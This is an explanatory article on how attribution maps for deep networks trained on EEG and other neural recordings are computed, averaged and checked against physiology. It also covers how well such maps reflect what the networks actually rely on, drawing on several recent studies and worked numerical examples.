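# Faithfulness and plausibility of attribution maps for deep models of neural recordings

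## Neural recordings, attribution methods and the terms used to judge them

From a few seconds of recorded brain activity, a deep neural network can predict, with varying success, which hand a person imagines moving, what stage of sleep they have reached or whether they are having a seizure. Because the prediction comes without an explanation, researchers often publish an attribution map alongside the accuracy figure. The map, usually shown as a coloured drawing of a head, gives each sensor a score at each moment of the recording, meant to express how much that piece of signal mattered to the output. A map is plausible if the colour lies where physiology would lead one to expect it and faithful if it matches what the network's output depends on, and it can have either property without the other.

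### What the recordings measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp, hundreds of times a second. The voltages come mostly from currents in the cortex and are measurable at the scalp only when many thousands of neighbouring neurons are active at the same time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026), a study of six large EEG models, lists four advantages of EEG for brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands: it needs no surgery, costs little, is portable and resolves time to the millisecond. But EEG also picks up noise from muscles, eye movements and the surroundings, and recordings differ between people, sessions and devices.

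Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same currents produce, using sensors in a helmet. The skull distorts magnetic fields much less than voltages, but the equipment is expensive and usually needs a shielded room. For intracranial recordings, surgeons place electrodes on the surface of the brain or inside it, nearly always as part of epilepsy treatment. These signals are cleaner and more local, but electrode positions differ between patients, which makes it hard to draw one map for a group.

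Most work on attribution maps in this field uses scalp EEG, but the same calculations apply to the other recordings because the network's input has the same form. The input is a table $X \in \mathbb{R}^{C \times T}$, with one row for each of $C$ channels (a channel is the signal from one sensor) and one column for each of $T$ time points. For example, four seconds of recording from 64 electrodes at 200 samples a second gives a 64 by 800 table, or 51,200 numbers. The attribution map is a table of the same size.

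The rows of that table are far from independent. Currents spread through brain tissue, fluid, skull and skin, so one source in the brain reaches many sensors and each sensor picks up many sources. This is volume conduction, and to a good approximation it is linear:

$$x(t) = A\,s(t) + n(t)$$

Here $s(t)$ lists the activity of the sources, each column of $A$ gives the strength with which one source reaches every sensor, and $n(t)$ is noise. In scalp EEG, few entries of $A$ are zero, so most sources reach most electrodes, and a high score at an electrode above the motor cortex does not show that the relevant source is in the motor cortex. The eyes and the heart are also electrical sources, and their signals spread in the same way. A network may also give weight to a suppressor channel, which has no task information of its own but helps to cancel noise in another channel.

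Preprocessing often mixes the channels again. Širca and colleagues use average referencing, which subtracts the average of all channels from each one. With 64 electrodes, every channel then contains a sixty-fourth of every other channel with the sign reversed, so a large blink signal at the forehead leaves a faint trace at the back of the head.

### The networks

One of the two model families relevant here is the compact convolutional network, which researchers train from scratch on each task. EEGNet represents this family. The version that Širca and colleagues tested has about 3,400 parameters. Its first layer slides short filters along the time axis, and the next combines all the channels with learned weights. This leaves a small set of mixed signals instead of a row for each electrode.

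An EEG foundation model is a network first trained on a large collection of unlabelled recordings and then adapted to a particular task. In the first stage, the network typically learns to fill in hidden parts of the signal. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes the usual input layout, which splits the recording along time into $P$ patches of length $L$, so that $T = P \cdot L$ and the table becomes a block of size $C \times P \times L$. Each patch is then converted into a vector, called a token. Most of these models are transformers, whose attention layers form weighted sums over the tokens, with weights computed from the tokens themselves.

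*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) describes the public base version of LaBraM, a typical model. It takes one-second patches from single channels, passes them through three convolutional blocks, adds learned codes for channel and position in time, and then applies twelve attention layers. It has 5.8 million parameters and was pre-trained on 2,500 hours of EEG. CBraMod has 4.9 million parameters and runs attention across channels and across time in two parallel streams. REVE is much larger, with 69 million parameters and over 60,000 hours of training data from 25,000 people. It computes position codes from the electrodes' three-dimensional coordinates, so it accepts any arrangement of sensors. BrainOmni, which was pre-trained on both EEG and MEG, compresses the channels into a fixed set of latent variables before its transformer. This compression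 complicates mapping attributions to electrodes, because most of the computation uses variables that don't correspond to individual electrodes.

The extra size improves accuracy less than one might expect. Širca and colleagues adapted the foundation models to ten tasks and scored them by balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies, for which chance is one divided by the number of classes. If one model that failed on almost every task is left out, the averages ranged from 0.647 for EEGNet to 0.707 for NeuroRVQ, another transformer. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues point out that other benchmarks, such as the recent NeuralBench, favour the foundation models more clearly. In practice, an attribution method has to propagate a score back through a handful of layers in EEGNet and through a dozen or more attention blocks in the others.

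### Plausibility, faithfulness, sensitivity and reliance

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers in natural language processing to distinguish the different qualities one might want from an explanation. Their opinion piece focuses on faithfulness. They objected to treating it as a yes-or-no property, a standard that perhaps no explanation can meet, and asked for a graded notion. A graded notion suits neural recordings well, because the sensible question about an attribution map is how closely it tracks the model, and whether it does so better than a rival or random map.

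*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) defines plausibility for images as how convincing a map looks to a human observer, and faithfulness as how accurate it is to the model. Anyone can check whether the highlighted pixels in a photograph of a dog lie on the dog, but nobody can see an imagined hand movement in the raw traces of a 64-channel recording. For neural recordings, plausibility therefore has to mean agreement with known physiology, such as central electrodes for movement and electrodes at the back of the head for vision. Physiology describes brains, whereas faithfulness concerns one trained network, so a map can be faithful without being plausible. If a network has learned to classify by eye movements, a faithful map will highlight the area around the eyes. It will look wrong to a physiologist, but it will describe the network better than a map that highlights the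 expected electrodes.

"What the output depends on" still leaves room for two readings, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from sliding between them.

Sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. It is a local property because it measures the slope at one point. Reliance is how much the trained model's output or accuracy suffers when the information in part of the input is destroyed. Ablation measures reliance by removing or replacing that part and running the model again. Test-time ablation leaves the trained model unchanged. Retraining without that part instead measures what a new model can do with the remaining data, so the result is evidence more about the recordings than about the original network.

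"Sensitivity" has other meanings in the sources. Nielsen and colleagues use it for how much the map changes when a little noise is added to the input. In the paper that introduced integrated gradients, it is the name of an axiom. Below, the word refers only to the slope.

### How the attribution methods work

Write $f(x)$ for the output under explanation, usually the network's score for one class, and $x_i$ for a single entry of the channels-by-time table.

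**The plain gradient** is the slope of the output with respect to each entry:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network yields all 51,200 values. In older papers, "saliency map" means the absolute value of $g_i$. The gradient measures only sensitivity. In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, it equals $w_i$ whatever the recording contains, so a dead electrode that records only zeros keeps its full score. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, which compares seven attribution methods on EEG networks, uses the linear case to explain why gradients can mislead.

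**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the value that is actually there:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the linear model this is $w_i x_i$, exactly the amount that the entry adds to the output, and the dead electrode's score drops to zero. For any other model the product is an extrapolation, the change in output predicted by following the tangent at $x$ until $x_i$ reaches zero. If the function bends on the way, the prediction is wrong.

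**Integrated gradients** deals with the bending by measuring the slope all along the way. The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of signal, and averages the gradient over the straight line from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Its main advantage is completeness, meaning that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This holds because the expression inside the integral, summed over $i$, is the rate at which $f$ changes along the line, and integrating a rate of change gives the total change. In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites 20 to 300 steps as enough to approximate the integral within 5 per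 cent, and *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* used 100 steps with an input of zeros as the baseline.

The original paper on integrated gradients claimed that it was the only method to satisfy certain axioms, but later researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) re-establishes uniqueness with four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a given class of methods. These axioms don't determine which baseline to use. For images, people use a black image. For EEG, the usual choice is zero on every channel, which is close to each channel's average after filtering, but no real recording is perfectly flat on every channel.

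**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** works backwards from the output and splits it up. Bach and colleagues published it in 2015. The output score is the starting relevance. At each layer, every unit hands its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. For a linear layer with $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$, the common ε-rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

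Apart from what the bias $b_j$ and the small constant ε absorb, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the output. The constant limits how large the scores become when $z_j$ is close to zero. For example, if a unit's two inputs contribute 6 and −5.9, then $z_j = 0.1$, and without the constant a relevance of 1 arriving at the unit would be split into 60 and −59. With ε = 0.1, it is split into 30 and −29.5. These scores are smaller, but they add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

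Širca and colleagues could not get usable LRP maps from NeuroRVQ. Its tokens have values of around 0.01, so the near-zero divisors in LRP multiplied relevance about a hundredfold at each of twelve blocks, and the maps retained no spatial information. They used gradient times input instead, both for NeuroRVQ and for BrainOmni, where a step that rounds the signal to a fixed codebook blocks the backward pass.

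The simple rule also has no answer for attention. An attention layer computes

$$O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three linear transforms of the tokens and $d$ is the length of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. In a linear layer the weights are fixed and all the credit goes to the input. Here the weights $A$ and the values $V$ both depend on the input, and someone has to decide how to share the credit for their product. AttnLRP, the attention-aware version that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives half to each:

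$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R_{jp}$$

with the matching expression for $V_{ip}$, summed over $j$. The product of $Q$ and $K$ gets the same treatment. For the softmax, which turns raw values $z_i$ into weights $s_i$ that sum to one, the method linearises the function at the current input, and the relevance becomes $R_i = z_i\,(R'_i - s_i\sum_k R'_k)$, where $R'$ is the relevance of the softmax output. Activation functions and normalisation layers pass relevance through unchanged.

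LRP is a family of rules, so the name alone does not specify the computation. For LaBraM, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used the attention rules above and, for the convolutional layers, the γ-rule, which favours positive contributions. At the input they used a rule that distributes relevance by squared weights and ignores the signal's amplitude. Širca and colleagues describe using the ε-rule for all linear layers of the same model. Two LRP maps of LaBraM may therefore differ only because they were computed with different rules. Methods with different names can also give the same result. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved conditions under which such methods coincide. In a network whose only non-linear step is the ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), LRP with the ε-rule equals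 gradient times input. The two methods give different results in EEGNet, which uses a smoother function, the ELU.

**Grad-CAM** looks at a late layer of the network and leaves the input alone. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer, that is, the output of one of its filters at every position. The method averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each map and uses the result as a weight:

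$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{u}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. Software then stretches $L^c$ to the size of the input. The resulting map is inherently coarse, and it can distinguish electrodes only if the chosen layer still has a position for each one. EEGNet's later layers do not, because the network has already merged the channels. Grad-CAM has further problems on transformers, which appear in deletion tests.

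Unlike these methods, which all use the network's internals, occlusion needs only its inputs and outputs. It masks a channel or a stretch of time, runs the model again and records the drop in output, $f(X) - f(X_{\text{masked}})$. This makes it both an attribution method and a small ablation experiment.

Attribution methods differ in what they compute. The plain gradient measures local slope, while integrated gradients and LRP divide the output, or its difference from the baseline, among the inputs. Gradient times input has the units of a contribution, but it uses only a single slope and divides the output correctly only where the function is close to linear. Grad-CAM instead highlights a region of a late layer. Širca and colleagues write in their limitations that attribution maps reveal sensitivity, while region perturbations test the effect of changing inputs. This is a sound warning, but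 sensitivity describes the gradient better than it describes LRP, which they used for four of their six maps and which can give a large score to an input whose slope is nearly zero.

### A saturated input

A two-input function shows how far these quantities can drift apart. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tanh(x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$$

and take the point $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 1$. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and flattens out towards 1, so at $x_1 = 5$ it has saturated: $\tanh(5) \approx 0.9999$. The output is about 1.1, and nearly all of it comes from $x_1$.

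| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.00018 | 0.1 | $x_2$ |
| Gradient times input | 0.0009 | 0.1 | $x_2$ |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.0 | 0.1 | $x_1$ |
| LRP | 1.0 | 0.1 | $x_1$ |
| Change in $f$ when the input goes to zero | 1.0 | 0.1 | $x_1$ |

The gradient for $x_2$ is about 550 times larger than the gradient for $x_1$, which correctly describes sensitivity, since changing $x_1$ from 5 to 5.1 barely changes the output. However, setting $x_1$ to zero reduces the output about ten times as much as removing $x_2$ does. Multiplying the gradient by the input does little to correct this, because the gradient for $x_1$ is so small that five times its value is still close to zero. Integrated gradients ranks the two inputs correctly because the path from 0 to 5 crosses the steep part of the curve. LRP also ranks them correctly because it assigns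 the value of tanh to $x_1$ without using the slope.

This kind of saturation is common in these networks. The ELU in EEGNet flattens out for negative values, and a softmax flattens out when one option dominates. So the slope may vanish for a channel that has already pushed the network firmly towards an answer.

The agreement between integrated gradients and ablation in the table depends partly on the choice of example. With the baseline at $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 0$, the integrated-gradients score of $x_1$ falls to $\tanh(5) - \tanh(4) \approx 0.0006$, again below the score of $x_2$, because the new baseline changes what counts as "absent", even though the function is the same. The inputs in the example also act separately, whereas channels in a network interact. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), setting either input to zero removes the whole output of 1, so the two ablation effects add up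 to 2. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline and the equal-split rule of AttnLRP both give each input 0.5. A method whose scores must add up to the output cannot also report the full effect of every removal when inputs interact. This is one reason to test a model's reliance on its inputs directly rather than infer it from a map, however good the map's formula.

### From scores to a topographic map

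What appears in print is rarely the full table of scores. It is a topographic map, with one value per channel drawn at the sensor's position on the head, and usually an average over hundreds of recordings. Širca and colleagues describe their route in enough detail to follow:

1. Compute a score for every channel and time point of each test trial, a trial being one short recording with one label.
2. Keep a trial only if the model classified it correctly and with a confidence above the 75th percentile.
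3. Divide each trial's scores by the 99th percentile of their absolute values and clip the result to the range from −1 to 1.
4. Take absolute values and average them over time, over trials and over the ten models from ten-fold cross-validation.
5. Colour the head accordingly.

Every step after the first is a choice, and each can alter the picture while the network stays the same.

Taking absolute values of attribution scores before averaging them over time can change which channel ranks highest, because EEG oscillates and the scores often do too. If channel A has scores of +1, −1, +1 and −1 over four time points and channel B has a steady +0.2, the plain average is 0 for A and 0.2 for B. The average of absolute values is 1 for A and 0.2 for B, so A now ranks highest. In a linear model with contribution scores, the signed sum over time equals the drop in output when the channel is set to zero,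 which is 0 for A and 0.8 for B, so the plain average ranks them correctly. Absolute values also remove the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it, as Širca and colleagues acknowledge, and the scores no longer add up to the output.

Keeping the signs also causes a problem when scores are averaged over trials. A channel that contributes +0.8 on every right-hand trial and −0.8 on every left-hand trial averages out to zero, although the network uses it every time. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues aggregate signed scores over all samples and then over time. Their patterns were nearly identical across repeated training runs except for the sign, which sometimes flipped for the whole head, so they interpreted only the magnitude. The flips may come from the same cancellation. Their models output a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other, and LRP scores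 sum to that number, so the sign of the grand average can depend on a run's slight bias towards one class. For a linear model, summing over time within each trial, taking the absolute value and only then averaging over trials would match how much the model relies on each channel. Neither study computes its aggregate map in that order.

An attribution map averaged over selected trials describes only those trials. Širca and colleagues drop ambiguous trials because the scores from these trials would add noise to the average, which is reasonable if the aim is to show the model at its most decisive. But this rule leaves at most a quarter of the test trials, and the map cannot show what went wrong in the errors or what the model relied on when it was unsure, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The rule also makes models harder to compare, because each model is confident about different trials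 and their maps may therefore summarise different recordings. High confidence also tends to occur with saturation, where gradient-based scores are least reliable as a guide to what the model uses.

Normalisation determines how much each trial contributes to an average attribution map. If the explained output is a two-class probability $p$, every gradient includes a factor of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. In a raw average, the less confident trial would outweigh the more confident one by a factor of about 24. Scaling each trial separately removes this imbalance but assumes that all trials should count equally. Averaging over the ten cross-validation models raises a more basic problem, because faithfulness is a relation between a map and a model, and the average does not describe any particular model. If seven models rely on one region and three on another, the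 average map combines the two regions even though no model relies on both.

The last step is to draw the map. Standard software interpolates between sensors to fill the whole scalp with smooth colour, whether the recording had 78 channels, as in one of the movement datasets in *Beyond Accuracy*, or 19, as in its seizure data. The scores belong to sensors, and volume conduction spreads the signal from one source across many sensors, so *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* overstates when it describes the interpolated map as revealing the source of the signals that contain important features. The smooth map also looks just like the maps of electrical activity that physiologists have drawn for decades, so readers may interpret it the same way. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues colour a separate cell around each electrode to avoid this confusion.

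Some authors clean up the scores before drawing the map. In one example in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, the raw map of a drowsy driver's EEG was too noisy to show a clear pattern. The authors set a threshold by hand and smoothed the remaining scores over a short window, which made the bursts of alpha rhythm that accompany drowsiness clearly visible at a few mostly central electrodes. They then tested the highlighted stretches by deleting them. Without such a test, an analyst who adjusts the threshold until the expected rhythm appears has made the map more plausible but learned nothing new about the network.

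## Comparing attribution maps with known physiology

Researchers most often check an attribution map by predicting from earlier physiology where on the head the task signal should appear, then seeing whether the map peaks there. This check needs no further computation and works with any attribution method. A match is more informative when the prediction was specific and an uninformative map would rarely have matched it.

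### Where the signal should appear

Movement has the best-documented pattern. At rest, the sensorimotor cortex, a strip that runs across the top of the brain from ear to ear, produces rhythms in the mu band (about 8 to 13 cycles a second) and the beta band (about 13 to 30). When a person moves a hand or imagines moving it, these rhythms weaken, mostly in the hemisphere opposite the hand. Physiologists call this event-related desynchronisation. A network that distinguishes left-hand from right-hand movement should therefore use electrodes C3 and C4, which lie over the hand areas, and their neighbours.

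Closing the eyes strengthens the alpha rhythm (roughly 8 to 12 Hz) at the back of the head. The P300 is a positive voltage that appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare event the person is waiting for, such as the flash of a chosen letter on a screen. For epileptic seizures, the expected location is the patient's own focus, the area of cortex where seizures begin, often in a temporal or frontal lobe.

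Širca and colleagues used this knowledge to draw up lists of electrodes for region ablation. The primary region contains the electrodes that should carry the task signal, and a control region serves for comparison. The lists also show how loosely "expected" electrodes can be defined. The last column below gives each region's approximate size in the standard electrode layouts.

| Task | Physiological basis | Primary region | Electrodes in the region |
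|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | Weaker mu and beta rhythms over sensorimotor cortex | Central, plus left and right centroparietal | 21 of 62 |
| Visual P300 | Response to the awaited flash | Middle posterior | 6 of 62 |
| Eyes open or closed | Rhythm changes at the back and front; eye movements at the front | Anterior and all posterior | 17 of 64 |
| Seizure detection | Temporal and frontal foci | Anterior, all frontal, left and right central | 11 of 19 |

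Most accounts place the P300's maximum over the parietal midline, around the electrode Pz. Širca and colleagues instead chose a region further back, where the dataset's creators had reported the response. Pz belongs to neither the primary nor the control region. A peak at Pz would have matched most accounts, and a peak at Oz, at the back of the head, matches the creators' report, so a sympathetic reader could accept either.

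The expected region for the eyes task includes the front of the head because people with open eyes blink and look around, which produces voltages at the frontal electrodes. This is correct for the recordings, but a network's map could match the expected region even if the network detected only blinks and used no brain activity.

### The maps of six networks

Širca and colleagues drew maps for EEGNet and five foundation models (CBraMod, LaBraM, NeuroRVQ, REVE and BrainOmni) on five datasets, covering executed movement, motor imagery, the visual P300, open or closed eyes, and seizures. These maps come from clean data, meaning the researchers had added no noise and removed no channels.

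The maps for the two movement tasks and the P300 matched known physiology best. Central and centroparietal electrodes tended to score highest for executed and imagined movement, while occipital electrodes, at the back of the head, tended to score highest for the P300. On the eyes task, most networks' maps emphasised the back of the head, with some relevance at the front. The maps for LaBraM, REVE, CBraMod and NeuroRVQ generally had compact peaks in the expected places.

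There were several exceptions. BrainOmni's scores were spread across the scalp, as were REVE's on the eyes task. On seizures, only CBraMod's map had a clear focus, over the temporal electrodes. On motor imagery, the maps of NeuroRVQ, LaBraM and EEGNet showed parietal relevance beside the central peak, and frontal relevance that may come from eye movements. The maps of REVE and CBraMod lacked this frontal relevance.

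Networks with sharper maps did not reliably perform better. On seizures, REVE had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.794, with a diffuse map, while CBraMod reached 0.760 with a map that had a temporal focus. On the eyes task, BrainOmni scored 0.852 with a diffuse map and NeuroRVQ scored 0.861 with a posterior one.

Diffuse maps are hard to interpret because they can arise in several ways. The network may combine information from the whole scalp, or the attribution method may have blurred the result. Širca and colleagues suggest the second explanation for BrainOmni, whose transformer works on abstract variables instead of electrodes. Averaging across patients could explain the seizure maps, since that dataset has 14 patients and their seizure foci may differ. If a network relied on left temporal electrodes for one patient and right frontal electrodes for another, each patient's map would be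 compact but the average would be spread out. Širca and colleagues acknowledge that using a single region for all patients is coarse and that the control electrodes may also carry seizure activity.

Širca and colleagues left two further movement datasets out of the maps after ablation gave unexpected results, which they attribute to eye movements. This makes the good matches weaker evidence that the maps agree with physiology, because the exclusion removed the cases in which a map was most likely to disagree. Excluding contaminated recordings is still reasonable when the question is whether networks can use brain signals.

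The other decision was to use gradient times input on NeuroRVQ and BrainOmni. Širca and colleagues had sound technical reasons for this, and they checked that the method produced patterns similar to those of AttnLRP on the other four networks. But they also cite its clearer spatial maps as an advantage. If researchers choose a method partly because its maps are clear, clear peaks are no longer independent evidence that the method works.

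The physiology also makes more specific predictions than these maps can test. Moving one hand should change the signal in the opposite hemisphere, but the main maps average over classes and so merge left and right. This change should occur in a known frequency band, and the P300 should occur at a known time, but a topographic map shows only location. A peak at C3 could reflect a weaker mu rhythm or some other signal at the same electrode. Separate maps for each hand would be of limited help, because a good classifier may compare the two hemispheres on every trial, and a faithful map would then highlight both.

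Širca and colleagues describe the maps as broadly consistent with the expected topographies and call this necessary but not sufficient evidence of trustworthy decoding. Their example is motor imagery, where the expected central peak appears together with relevance that may come from the eyes.

### From a match to a claim about the network

Many papers go further and treat agreement with physiology as evidence of what the network has learned to use. *EEG-PRIME* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a foundation model that classifies recordings by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. Its Q-Former component uses attention to gather information from EEG tokens, each covering a short stretch of time. For motor imagery, the researchers compared the attention on each token with the strength of event-related desynchronisation in the same stretch.

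Attention and desynchronisation were both strongest from about 0.5 to 2 seconds after onset, and their Pearson correlation across all tokens and trials was 0.830. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former "learns to selectively focus on" the time windows that matter physiologically. They also present gradient-based saliency maps as a way to assess the plausibility of what the model has learned.

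The correlation supports a narrower conclusion. Each token combines all the channels, so the attention weights show when the model gathers information but not from which electrodes. Eye movements that follow the cue to start imagining could fall in the same window. A token with a high attention weight may still contribute little to the output, because its contribution also depends on the values that the weight multiplies.

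A correlation pooled over tokens and trials can also arise from average timing alone. If desynchronisation and attention both peaked at the fourth of the eight tokens on every trial, the pooled correlation would be high even if their variation from trial to trial were unrelated. Researchers could check for this by pairing the attention from each trial with the desynchronisation from another. If the correlation barely fell, it would reflect the shared time course and not a response to the desynchronisation in each trial. To show that the model relies on the windows with high attention, they would have to destroy the signal in those windows and compare the effect with that of destroying it in other windows.

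### Tasks without a clear expected pattern

For some tasks, physiology gives no clear pattern to match attribution maps against. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a convolutional network to distinguish 70 people with major depression from 70 healthy controls. They applied five attribution methods to it: integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, permutation feature importance and DeepSHAP. The methods agreed in part, repeatedly highlighting frontal, temporal and posterior regions, especially on the right.

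Šarčević and Frid describe these patterns as broadly consistent with several earlier findings on depression. They also note that depression has no agreed EEG biomarker, although studies have reported changes in alpha, theta and gamma activity, frontal asymmetry, signal complexity and connectivity. With so many candidates, a map is unlikely to contradict all of them. Frontal, temporal and posterior electrodes also make up most of the 19-electrode layout. The paper rightly presents its analysis as exploratory.

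Even a narrower match would not show what the network had detected. The controls in this study took no psychiatric medication, but the listed criteria do not exclude patients who did. The men with depression were also about nine years older on average than the male controls. Medication and age both affect EEG. If a network used either difference, its map could still highlight regions reported in earlier depression studies.

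Intracranial recordings pose a different problem, because surgeons place the electrodes where the patient's treatment requires them. In *Assembling the Mind's Mosaic*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded imagined speech from electrodes inside the brain of one participant, who worked through 515 everyday Chinese sentences. They also analyzed how much different brain regions contributed. They describe the processing of meaning as distributed across the brain, so we can't use textbook physiology to pick out a few electrodes where a map should peak.

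Researchers can also check an attribution map against data by training a decoder on each electrode alone and correlating the decoders' accuracies with the electrodes' saliency in the full network. This check is more specific to the participant than a comparison with textbook physiology, but single-electrode accuracy measures the information available at each electrode, which may differ from the information the full network uses.

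Suppose four electrodes, decoded separately, give accuracies of 75, 75, 60 and 50 per cent, where 50 is chance. The first two carry the same information, and the full network uses only the first. It also uses the fourth, a suppressor channel, to cancel noise in the first. A faithful map might then give scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0.8. Its correlation with single-electrode accuracy is about −0.1, while an unfaithful map that reproduced the four accuracies would have a correlation of 1. Faithful scores and single-electrode accuracies may be closer in real intracranial data, because the signals are more local and neighbouring electrodes share less, but the correlation still compares the map with the recordings and not with the network.

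### How often a poor map would match

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a value on a match. Let $M$ be the event that the map peaks in the expected region and $F$ the event that the map is faithful. Observing a match multiplies the odds in favour of faithfulness by

$$\frac{P(M \mid F)}{P(M \mid \text{not } F)}$$

If an unfaithful map puts its peak at a random electrode, the chance that the peak falls in the expected region is that region's share of the electrodes. Even if a faithful map always peaked in the expected region, a peak in the seizure region would raise the odds that the map is faithful by a factor of at most 19/11, or 1.7. The limit is about 3 for motor imagery, 3.8 for the eyes task and 10 for the P300. By this measure, a peak in the small P300 region is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a peak in the seizure region, which is weak evidence.

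The random-electrode assumption makes the check look more informative than it is, because unfaithful maps often have structure of their own. If the gradients were equally large at every electrode and the closed-eyes alpha rhythm were three times as strong at the back of the head as elsewhere, gradient times input would give posterior electrodes scores about three times as high. The map would then match the physiology without reflecting anything the network had learned. A better baseline is to apply the same attribution method to a network with random weights, or to one trained on shuffled labels, and see how often those maps match the physiology.

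Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. Širca and colleagues compared their maps by inspection, and they write that relevance "broadly" concentrates on appropriate regions and that the maps "often" emphasise them. These descriptions are reasonable, but readers can't use them to calculate how far the agreement exceeds chance. Researchers who choose the expected region after seeing the map can also widen it until the peak falls inside. A numerical overlap score, with the region fixed in advance, avoids both problems.

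*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) compares attribution maps with known anatomy in cardiac ultrasound rather than neural recordings. The networks estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. An expert traced the ventricle, which is the region the maps are expected to highlight. Han and Kim divided each frame into a 7-by-7 grid, kept roughly the top 30 per cent of each attribution map and measured how much of that portion fell inside the tracing.

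Random maps put through the same procedure gave a chance overlap of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid. The maps of two networks trained on the adult scans had similar overlap relative to chance, at 3.55 times chance for VideoMAE, a transformer, and 4.20 times for R(2+1)D, a convolutional network.

Han and Kim also used ablation to test whether the networks depended on the ventricle. They filled it with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan and recorded how far the estimate moved, then did the same to a control region of equal area. Replacing the ventricle moved the estimate six times as far as replacing the control region for R(2+1)D, but only twice as far for VideoMAE. In 62 per cent of VideoMAE's cases, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the region highlighted by the map moved the estimate appreciably more than replacing the control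 region. Overlap in those cases was still 3.39 times chance, so the maps highlighted the ventricle almost as strongly even when the network did not measurably depend on it.

Han and Kim emphasise the contrast between an 18 per cent difference in overlap and a threefold difference in the ablation ratio, but the two scales are not directly comparable. Chance overlap is 0.164, so overlap cannot exceed about six times chance, whereas the ablation ratio has no upper limit. The attribution methods also differed between the networks, so part of the difference in overlap may come from the method.

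The comparison within each network avoids these difficulties. Han and Kim tested whether overlap could identify the scans on which the network depended most on the ventricle. They measured the probability that a scan with high dependence has a higher overlap than one with low dependence, where guessing gives 0.5. The probability was 0.52 for VideoMAE, so overlap gave almost no information about that network's reliance on the ventricle, and 0.67 for R(2+1)D, where it gave modest information. Noise in the ablation is unlikely to explain these results, because two independent rounds agreed closely (reliability between 0.90 and 0.98).

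Overlap and reliance could also move in opposite directions. When Han and Kim tested R(2+1)D on scans of children, overlap rose from 4.20 to 4.71 times chance, while the ablation ratio fell from 6.0 to 3.4. Someone looking only at the maps would have concluded that the network relied on the ventricle more in children.

The ablation result also depended on design choices. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only the two of 32 frames that the expert had traced, the effect on VideoMAE was no larger than that of the control, because the other 30 frames still contained the information. These numbers don't apply directly to EEG, where sensors record mixtures of sources and the expected regions have no traced outline. But an overlap score for EEG would have the same limitation, since it compares a map with a region that someone drew and doesn't measure how the network responds when that region's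 signal is removed.

### What the check can catch

Comparing maps with physiology is useful mainly when the two disagree. On motor imagery, the frontal relevance in three of the six networks gave Širca and colleagues a reason to suspect eye movements. Accuracy alone would not have raised that concern, since NeuroRVQ, one of the three, had a balanced accuracy of 0.809 on that task, close to the best result. Finding such a problem before anyone builds a device on the network is well worth the few minutes it takes to look at a map.

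A match with known physiology also has some value. For well-studied tasks such as hand movement, physiologists know that particular electrodes carry a usable signal, and a network that performs well on new people has probably found it. A faithful map should then usually look plausible. If a map peaks in a small region fixed in advance, and maps from randomised networks do not, we can reasonably rule out that the map is just noise. But the map may still show where the recordings are informative rather than which of those signals the network uses. This is harder to rule out because both kinds of map would match the physiology.

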